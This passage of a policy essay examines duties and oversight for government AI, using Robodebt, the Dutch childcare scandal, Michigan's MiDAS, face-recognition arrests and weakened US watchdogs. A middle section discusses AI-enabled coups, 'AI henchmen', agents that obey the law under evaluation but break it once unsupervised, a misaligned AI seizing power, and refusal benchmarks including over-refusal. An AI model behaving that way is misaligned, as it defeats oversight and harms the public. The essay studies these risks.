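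The argument for stronger obligations needs a further premise, that obligations should increase with the damage an error can do and the difficulty of undoing it. Most people already accept this for other dangers, which is why an airliner needs more testing than a bicycle. But the premise applies to particular uses of AI rather than to government as a whole. A council chatbot that books tennis courts can't compel anyone to do anything, so it needs no more testing than a private club's chatbot.

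Governments make most of the decisions about detention, asylum and benefits, so a law that set duties according to the harm at stake could require more of government without singling it out. The extra duties would also have to prevent the extra harm, which a longer form to fill in would not do.

### Robodebt in Australia

In July 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, of the later public inquiry.

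Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave yearly income. The Robodebt scheme divided that income evenly across the fortnights, then calculated debts from the gap between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains.

Suppose a woman works full-time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she leaves her job to study and earns nothing for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000. While studying, she claims a benefit that, simplified for this example, pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 that fortnight. Because she earns nothing, she correctly receives the full A$500 each fortnight, or A$6,500 in all.

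Averaged over the year, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100. Under the scheme, the government calculates that it overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, singled out students and people with irregular hours in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). Robodebt left it to them to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier.

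The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about A$4,000 each. The people who received the letters exposed the problem, with help from lawyers, academics and politicians. Wilkie (2023), a member of parliament, recalls in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* that he raised it with ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016, after distressed constituents came to him. Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

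### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents could claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. When the tax authority suspected fraud, it often demanded a whole year's benefit back, sometimes over a small paperwork mistake. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

The Dutch tax authority used data on applicants' dual nationality in its anti-fraud work and in an automatic system that classified risk, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines. It should have deleted this data in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held dual nationality records for more than 1.4 million people. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator called this unlawful and discriminatory (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020).

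The authority also kept a secret blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, including children and some of the parents caught up in the affair. It used the list from 2013 until 2020, when the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021). In AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), the regulator's chairman said the tax authority had often labelled people wrongly, "with dire consequences".

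In December 2021 the regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for using nationality data, setting aside an internal policy that normally limited fines to €1 million per breach (Pinsent Masons, *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*). In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million for the blacklist, its highest fine up to then (Clifford Chance, *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record-breaking GDPR fine*, 2022). The second fine came to less than €14 for each person on the list, and none of the money went to them.

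Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, although he returned as prime minister. In an article reprinted by the Maryland General Assembly, Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had investigated the affair, blamed "a total lack of checks and balances".

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and treated many discrepancies as fraud. It also searched six years of old claims, so people who had long since found work could be accused. Its victims spent seven years suing the state.

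The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had added large penalties automatically, according to Bridge Michigan. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) says the state auditor reported in April 2016 that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

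Accounts of MiDAS, including one from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), often give an error rate of 93%. But that figure covers only findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The auditor's similar figure of 92% comes from appeals, which innocent people are more likely to file. Whatever the true rate, the $20 million settlement would come to only $500 for each of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, and Michigan Public (2022) reported that not all of them could claim.

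All five premises apply in Michigan. The state used records that employers had to supply, repeated one fault across tens of thousands of claims, treated its findings as valid and seized money from people who had no other unemployment office to turn to.

### What carries over to current AI

These systems were mostly rule-based or used simple statistics, so they are poor evidence of how accurate a current model would be. Robodebt's central fault was a division sum, MiDAS mainly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch authority used a list and a risk score. A language model given the student's payslips might well have detected that she stopped work in December.

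The agencies' methods apply much better to modern models. An official can presume that a modern model is right, notify people badly and collect the money before anyone checks, as officials did with the older systems.

Errors made by current AI may also be harder to expose than Robodebt's. Anyone could show with simple arithmetic why averaging was wrong, and the formula made the same mistake for everyone in the same position. A current model may misread one claimant's file but not her neighbour's, so her lawyer has no faulty formula to show a judge. The agency can run the model on thousands of files to look for patterns, but the claimant can't. Testing before use therefore matters more for current AI than it did for Robodebt.

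### A face match that led to jail

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in jail after face recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect in North Dakota.

McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports that the woman's complaint accuses the police of arresting her on the basis of a face recognition match alone. She is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition. No court has yet decided whether the police broke the law.

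Accurate software can still produce false matches if police search enough photographs. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons. A search of 50 million photographs would return about 50 innocent people. Police guidance therefore generally treats a match as a lead to investigate.

Written guidance did not stop police in Florence, Kentucky, from arresting Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque after a face recognition match. He points out in his complaint that the department's own policy did not allow a match to establish identity by itself. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case proceed and ruled that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face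 Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches, and the count excludes cases that nobody discovered.

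### Did courts and inquiries put things right?

Journalists, judges and auditors helped end all three benefits scandals, and a government fell, as defenders of lighter duties can point out. But the dates show that this took a long time.

| System | In use | What ended it | Later consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | Public criticism and a test case in the Federal Court | Refunds from 2020; inquiry report in July 2023 |
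| Dutch blacklist | 2013 to 2020 | Press reports | Record fine in April 2022 |
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | Complaints and a lawsuit | Final approval of the settlement in January 2024 |

Courts also handled individual cases without stopping the systems. Australian tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging, but Robodebt went on producing debts for other people, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The inquiry criticised the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two watchdogs that might have intervened, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

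Before launch, officials could have compared averaged income with real payslips for a few hundred people and found the fault within weeks. But a test helps only if officials act on the result, and the Robodebt inquiry found that they showed remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The cases therefore also support requiring an agency to prove a debt, and have a person check it, before taking any money, which is a stricter rule than companies usually face.

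### Do companies cause comparable harm?

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after false matches led its staff to follow, search and accuse innocent shoppers, and in some cases to call the police.

This is a good reason to regulate companies, so it supports equal duties for government, not weaker ones. It counts against stronger duties for government only where a company has similar power over people. Rite Aid humiliated shoppers, but it couldn't take their tax refunds or detain them for six months. A firm that runs a prison or decides benefit claims for a ministry has that kind of power, and should have the same duties as the ministry.

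### Would caution deny people useful services?

The delays the Stanford critics warned about do the most harm when AI gives people a benefit, such as a faster unemployment payment or an earlier cancer diagnosis.

Robodebt and MiDAS took money from claimants, so delaying them by a year would have postponed the recovery of some genuine overpayments but deprived no claimant of a service. Legislators could reserve the stricter duties for AI that helps an agency cut off a payment, demand money or detain someone, and let agencies adopt tools that help people faster. If a tool speeds up most payments but holds back suspicious ones, the strict duties should cover the part that holds payments back.

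### When officials can no longer refuse

The failures above happened because officials carried out bad policies. A separate argument for stronger duties concerns officials who refuse to carry out such policies. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders and soldiers did not carry out orders to remove the lawmakers, who voted within hours to end martial law.

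An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that capable AI could remove this need. It describes three dangers: a leader could replace officials with AI that obeys only the leader, someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others trust, and a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself. The heads of AI companies could pose some of the same dangers, so the argument doesn't justify lighter duties for business, but a head of state already commands an army and a police force.

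Government AI could be dangerous even without a coup. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to refuse fewer unlawful orders than human officials would, because it does not face prosecution under the next president. They also expect fewer leaks, since agencies will design AI to keep secrets, and they expect AI to act too quickly for courts to stop it. These are forecasts, and they acknowledge that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

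In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could give presidents the control over the bureaucracy that they have long claimed in theory. In a later conversation, he imagined an "oracle", an AI trained on the president's preferences that officials would have to consult before making a decision. His example was a model that scores every asylum application, which one president could adjust to reject nearly everyone and another to accept nearly everyone.

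The law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned this in the same conversation, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy, so more presidential control could be more democratic. He asked why anyone would call it dictatorship if the law still constrained the AI, and doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system in the next three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that nobody is sure how to make AI obey the law, and that even a 10% increase in presidential power would be significant.

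Goldsmith's point about elections is strong when the orders are lawful, because a civil servant who quietly blocks a policy that voters chose is a poor safeguard for democracy. The argument from concentrated power is therefore best limited to unlawful orders. Human officials are an unreliable check even on those, since Australian public servants ran the unlawful Robodebt scheme for more than four years. But some officials do refuse, and a government that replaces them with AI would lose that check unless the AI could refuse too.

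Current models provide only part of it. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with taking power from someone else. On average, the models refused 23.6% of all requests and 41.3% of those that would take power from a whole society. Many of the requests could be legitimate, and none specified an illegal method, so a perfect model would not refuse them all. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results. Still, the models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests that targeted a society.

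### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that legislators require AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They call an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman", because it obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

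In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But if an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner couldn't sue it under that law, which allows claims only against a "person". The medical staff didn't know the note was false, and sovereign immunity may protect the state, so the prisoner could be left with nobody to sue.

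Legislators could close this gap by letting the prisoner sue the state, but the money would not restore his sight. An agent that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury. A government could also avoid the problem by not using AI agents at all, but O'Keefe and his co-authors are sceptical of such a broad ban because it would deprive the public of the agents' benefits.

The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide what the law means. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired three of the military's top lawyers. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* describes the firings as part of an effort to give the president control over legal interpretation. An AI that followed the White House's reading of the law would refuse very little, but one that relied on its own reading could overrule elected officials, as the Pentagon feared a supplier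 might do.

A model may also merely appear to comply. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of agents that follow the law under evaluation and break it once supervision weakens. A commenter on the coup report argued that a leader who seized power with AI would have to trust it, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

Other critics worry about too much obedience. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people evade even unjust or absurd rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI could obstruct legal reform and give unprecedented power to whoever controls the agents. But an AI that refuses to break the law does not have to enforce it on everyone else. For example, it could refuse to forge a medical note without reporting every speeding driver.

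Scholars discussed many of these problems at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few participants disputed that the threat of being sued would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The report concludes that the case for the proposal is stronger in government than in business. The participants may have been unusually sympathetic, since the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, hosted the workshop.

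A narrower duty would avoid some of the difficulty. Legislators could require government agents to refuse plainly illegal acts, such as forging records or defying a court order, and to send uncertain cases to a human lawyer. Developers would still have to show that the agents refuse when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them.

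## Who checks government AI, and with what powers

If agencies have a duty to test AI, or to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders, someone has to check that they meet it. How well this works depends on whether the checker is independent of the agency, can see its records, can order changes, and is protected from removal by the people it checks. The table compares six forms of oversight. Its example of an independent regulator is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), and most of the other examples are American.

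| Form of oversight | Independent? | Can see the records? | Can order a change? | Can those it checks remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's chief AI officer | No, works for the agency's head | Yes | Yes, within the agency | Yes |
| Inspector general | Partly; works inside the agency but also reports to Congress | Yes, by law | No | Yes, the president can |
| Legislature's audit office (GAO) | Yes | Yes, by law, but agencies can stall | No | No, only Congress can |
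| Independent regulator (EDPS) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU's Court of Justice, though the Commission lists the candidates for the next term |
| Courts | Yes | Only what a case brings out | Yes, if someone sues | No, US federal judges normally serve for life |
| Public register | No, agencies write their own entries | Readers see only what agencies publish | No | The government can change or close it |

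The chief AI officer is the best informed of these overseers and can act fastest. If a model starts misreading claims, the officer could have it switched off the same day, while a court might take years. But OMB's memorandum M-25-21 also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so an officer who stops a popular project has to explain the decision to a boss who wanted the project.

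Inspectors general and GAO are better placed to criticise, but an agency can ignore their advice. CISA's cloud security directive showed that the power to give orders isn't enough either if nobody can enforce them. The EDPS and the courts come closest to passing all four tests, though the EDPS visits few institutions each year and courts can act only when someone sues.

### When agencies withhold records

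The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a Trump administration project to modernise federal technology and cut costs. The executive order that created it on 20 January 2025 required agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress asked GAO whether agencies had protected their data, and GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports the results of an audit that ran from March 2025 to September 2026.

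The audit covered data protection, not AI, but an AI auditor would ask much the same questions. GAO wanted to know which systems DOGE's teams at six agencies could use, whether the agencies had controls to make the teams follow security rules, and whether the teams followed them. The table combines GAO's findings with details from *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026).

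| Agency | Which systems could the team use? | Did the team follow security rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Confirmed access to eight systems | Limited records: six members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training |
| Department of Education | Said two of the six members had access, but not at what level | Limited records |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial information | Limited records: two members took privacy and security training |
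| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | No answer |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No answer | No answer |

Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. GAO could not establish how much the teams could see or change in those systems. After 18 months, it could not assure Congress that any of the six agencies had protected its data. GAO did not find that anyone had misused the data, and the missing records are not evidence that anyone did.

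NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO lacked authority to run an audit at the request of a ranking member, the most senior member of a committee's minority party. NOAA was one of two agencies that challenged GAO's authority, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. The argument has some basis in the law, which requires GAO to act when a committee asks, but the law also lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative, so the objection looks weak. If accepted, it would matter a great deal in practice, because the minority has the most reason to request an audit when one party controls the White House and Congress.

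The consumer bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also complained of an "undue burden on its operations". Agencies have reason to be careful with details of their security. GAO replied that it must keep such material as confidential as the agency does, and that it had routinely obtained it from these agencies before.

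Two earlier audits of DOGE show what GAO can find when it gets the records. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the board's systems in the period it examined. At the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, it found that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly because controls were incomplete. GAO made six recommendations to the bureau in April 2026, and the bureau had carried out none of them by September.

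GAO ran into the same difficulty at the White House. In August 2026 GAO reported on 206 DOGE staff who had held posts in the Executive Office of the President. Officials there said DOGE staff got the same ethics training as everyone else but gave GAO no records to confirm it. MeriTalk reported that records from ten agencies were also missing or incomplete, so GAO couldn't tell how many staff had met the rules.

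GAO can sue an agency for records, but lawsuits are slow and uncertain. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for his energy task force's records, and a judge dismissed the case. An agency that refuses to cooperate therefore risks little more than a critical report. Veterans Affairs, which gave GAO no answers about its systems, reports the most high-impact AI.

### When the president removes the watchdogs

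On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for both. Eight months later they had received no reply, according to CBS News.

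Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued, including those of Veterans Affairs and of Health and Human Services. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that President Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that Trump could have given proper notice and fired them again a month later, so they had not suffered the irreparable harm that reinstatement requires (Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025)).

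Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss officials. After that ruling, in July 2026, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The inspectors general could still be awarded back pay, but they probably won't get their old jobs back.

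The Senate has meanwhile confirmed replacements. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now audits. Trump also replaced the acting heads of three inspectors general's offices, which the law allows if the new head comes from an inspector general's office. Those he replaced included René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Senate confirmed more oversight nominees in August 2026, some of them to lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or weakened.

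In 2026, after the firings, two inspector general offices still published critical audits of the IRS's AI and CISA's cloud security directive. But every inspector general now knows that a president can fire them without following the notice rule and that a court might not reinstate them. If this deters some of them from starting audits, the effect would be hard to measure.

#### The privacy board

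The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, including secret surveillance. Its work matters for AI because M-25-21 exempts many counterterrorism systems. The EU's 2023 adequacy decision for certified American companies also relies partly on the board's reviews.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign or be fired. The removals left only one member, a Republican, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both in his first term.

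Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the firings were unlawful and ordered the board to reinstate the fired members. He wrote that the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" if the president could fire members at will, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The panel thought the government would probably win because the law that created the board doesn't clearly limit the president's power to remove its members.

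The appeals court then paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In mid-November 2026, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was still urging the court to protect the board (James 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

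Walton's order allowed Felten to serve until January 2026 at the latest, so a victory now could return only LeBlanc, whose term runs to January 2028. With only one other member, the board would still lack a quorum.

#### The administration's legal position

The administration argues that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. It considers limits on firing inspectors general unconstitutional for that reason. It also argued that the 2022 law, even if valid, doesn't make the president wait 30 days before firing them, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. The White House called the fired inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

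On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted much of the constitutional argument. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as reasoning that officials answer to the president, "and the President to the people".

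This democratic argument is serious when applied to officials who make policy. A regulator who fines companies uses real power, and voters can't remove her. The argument is less convincing for officials who only investigate and report, because the president is then choosing who reports on his own administration. Walton made a similar point when he refused to suspend his order, saying that the privacy board's powers were only advisory (Midpage's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy*). *Slaughter* doesn't plainly settle the inspectors general's case either, since a notice rule delays a dismissal without forbidding it.

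The ruling gives GAO some protection. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and GAO is the clearest example. But *Bowsher v. Synar* prevents GAO from ordering an agency to switch off its AI.

Congress will therefore find it hard to create an AI watchdog that can both give orders and resist dismissal. It might do so through inferior officers, who rank below agency heads. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a district judge upheld these officers' protections against dismissal, in the first case on the question since *Slaughter*. Higher courts may disagree, so one district court's ruling is a weak basis for a new institution.

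### What a public register can do

Journalists and lawyers can use a public register to check government AI tools, so this oversight doesn't depend on a watchdog whom a president could fire. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began in 2021, is among the best known. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact directly with the public, so it leaves out most office software.

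The register grew very slowly at first, even after ministers announced in February 2024 that it would become compulsory for central departments. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of getting departments to use it, said that "just because something is agreed in a meeting" doesn't mean teams will send in their records (Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*). Her team then worked through departments in stages.

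The results since then are much better. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports over 70 records in the register in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by spring 2026. A private collection, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, had 136 records from 73 public bodies by August 2026, about six times as many records as in early 2025. The mandate had failed on its own, but it worked better once a central team chased departments and helped them fill in the form.

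The government also met its main target, which was for departments to publish their tools by the end of 2025. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so a department could leave out a fraud detector it bought that April. It also excluded arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies outside the main departments, such as the Student Loans Company. In February 2026 a minister was still describing a "phased mandatory rollout", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

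Coverage is thinnest in local government, where publishing is voluntary. England has around 300 councils, and the collection includes only 73 public bodies in total, so most councils are missing. Of 36 records the government called recent in May 2025, only ten came from councils and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland (Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)). The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows public bodies to withhold information that would harm law enforcement or let people game a system. Nobody outside government knows how many tools are missing, so it isn't possible to calculate what share the register covers.

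Australia set a firmer deadline, requiring nearly 100 federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI by the end of February 2025. Almost 40% missed it, according to InnovationAus' *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*. A year later, researchers reported that many of the statements were hard to find or contained little information (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)).

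A register is still worth having because the other checks depend on it. A claimant can't sue over a fraud score she has never heard of, and an auditor needs a list of systems to choose from. But listing a system doesn't force the agency to fix it, so a register works best alongside a remedy that can compel changes.

### Suspending systems and reviewing labels

M-25-21's rule on stopping non-compliant AI is weak because the agency itself decides whether and when to stop. Congress could make suspension automatic. If an agency had not filed its test results and impact assessment with its inspector general by a set date, it would lose the legal authority to act on the AI's output.

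Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal form needs a current approval number from OMB, and the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks one. An AI law could similarly make a debt unenforceable if the agency calculated it with a system that had no valid assessment. A person wrongly accused of fraud could then point to the missing assessment and wouldn't need to prove that the model was wrong. Any court could apply this remedy, so it wouldn't require a new watchdog.

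Suspending a system because an agency missed a test filing can harm the people who rely on it. If a hospital had to switch off software that helps doctors find tumours, patients could die. The law would need an exception for such cases, and if a benefits model is suspended, staff should process the claims so that payments continue. Someone also has to read the test results, because an agency could file a poor test on time.

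Automatic suspension would achieve little if agencies could avoid it by removing a system's high-impact label. To prevent this, someone outside the agency could approve waivers and decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact. Europol already has to consult the European Data Protection Supervisor before it starts certain projects. US agencies made 110 such decisions in their 2025 inventories. If each review took three working days, reviewing them all would take 330 working days, or about a year and a half of one person's time.

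Delay would probably cost agencies more than the reviewer's salary. A time limit would help by letting the agency go ahead if the reviewer had not replied within 30 days. Choosing the reviewer is harder. OMB could start immediately without a new law, but it is part of the White House. An inspector general could publish a nonbinding opinion on each decision, and the agency's chief AI officer would have to explain any disagreement to Congress.

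### Budgets and lawsuits

Legislators can withhold an agency's funding until it meets a condition. From the late 1990s, Congress barred the IRS from spending its computer modernisation funds until the agency had submitted a spending plan that GAO had reviewed. Congress could similarly bar an agency from buying a new high-impact AI system until GAO had seen the safeguards on its existing ones. This would also give agencies a reason to answer GAO's letters.

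A budget condition can easily hurt the wrong people. An agency that lacks testers won't hire them if Congress freezes its testing budget, so the condition should restrict spending on new purchases but not on safeguards. Legislators also have to be willing to use it against their own party's administration.

A right to sue lets people act without relying on legislators or watchdogs. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people claim at least $1,000 from a federal agency that deliberately mishandles their records, but only if they prove actual damages. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that these don't include emotional distress, in a case brought by a pilot whose HIV status one agency had unlawfully revealed to another. An AI law could close this gap with a fixed payment to anyone harmed by a high-impact system that lacked a safeguard. At $1,000 each, the roughly 40,000 people whom Michigan's unemployment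 system wrongly accused would have received $40 million, twice the settlement they won.

A right to sue would make agencies spend money on lawyers and payouts, and might lead them to test low-risk tools too heavily out of fear. Limiting lawsuits to high-impact AI and to people who suffered some loss would reduce both problems. The law would also have to require agencies to tell people when AI was involved, a duty OMB dropped in 2025. It should specify the remedy, because the fired inspectors general proved that the president broke the law and still didn't get their jobs back.

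### Contracts and secret systems

A government can also use its contracts to apply commercial duties to public uses that the law exempts. Public buyers in the EU can use model clauses that require an AI supplier to manage risks, document the system and allow audits. These clauses were published with the European Commission's support. The Commission's own contract with Microsoft became much stricter after the EDPS ordered changes. A defence ministry could use similar terms to get a full technical file for a system that the AI Act exempts, which would help if the police later wanted to use the system.

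Suppliers may charge more to meet such contract terms, and small firms may not bid. A contract also does little unless the agency is willing to enforce it, since a claimant usually can't enforce a contract she didn't sign. The terms should therefore let the audit office inspect the supplier's records directly. Contracts can't replace law for systems that an agency builds itself.

Reviewers of secret systems need security clearances. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads a team of judges and inspectors who oversee surveillance by the intelligence services and police. The judges must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner on new technology. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years but generally can't remove the commissioner without a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

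The commissioner oversees surveillance, so military AI oversight based on the British model would need a wider remit. It would also need staff who hold security clearances and can test AI systems. Such people are probably scarce, given the vacancies in the Pentagon's Responsible AI office. In the United States, the closest equivalent for reviewing whole counterterrorism programmes is the privacy board, which can only give advice, even when it has a quorum.
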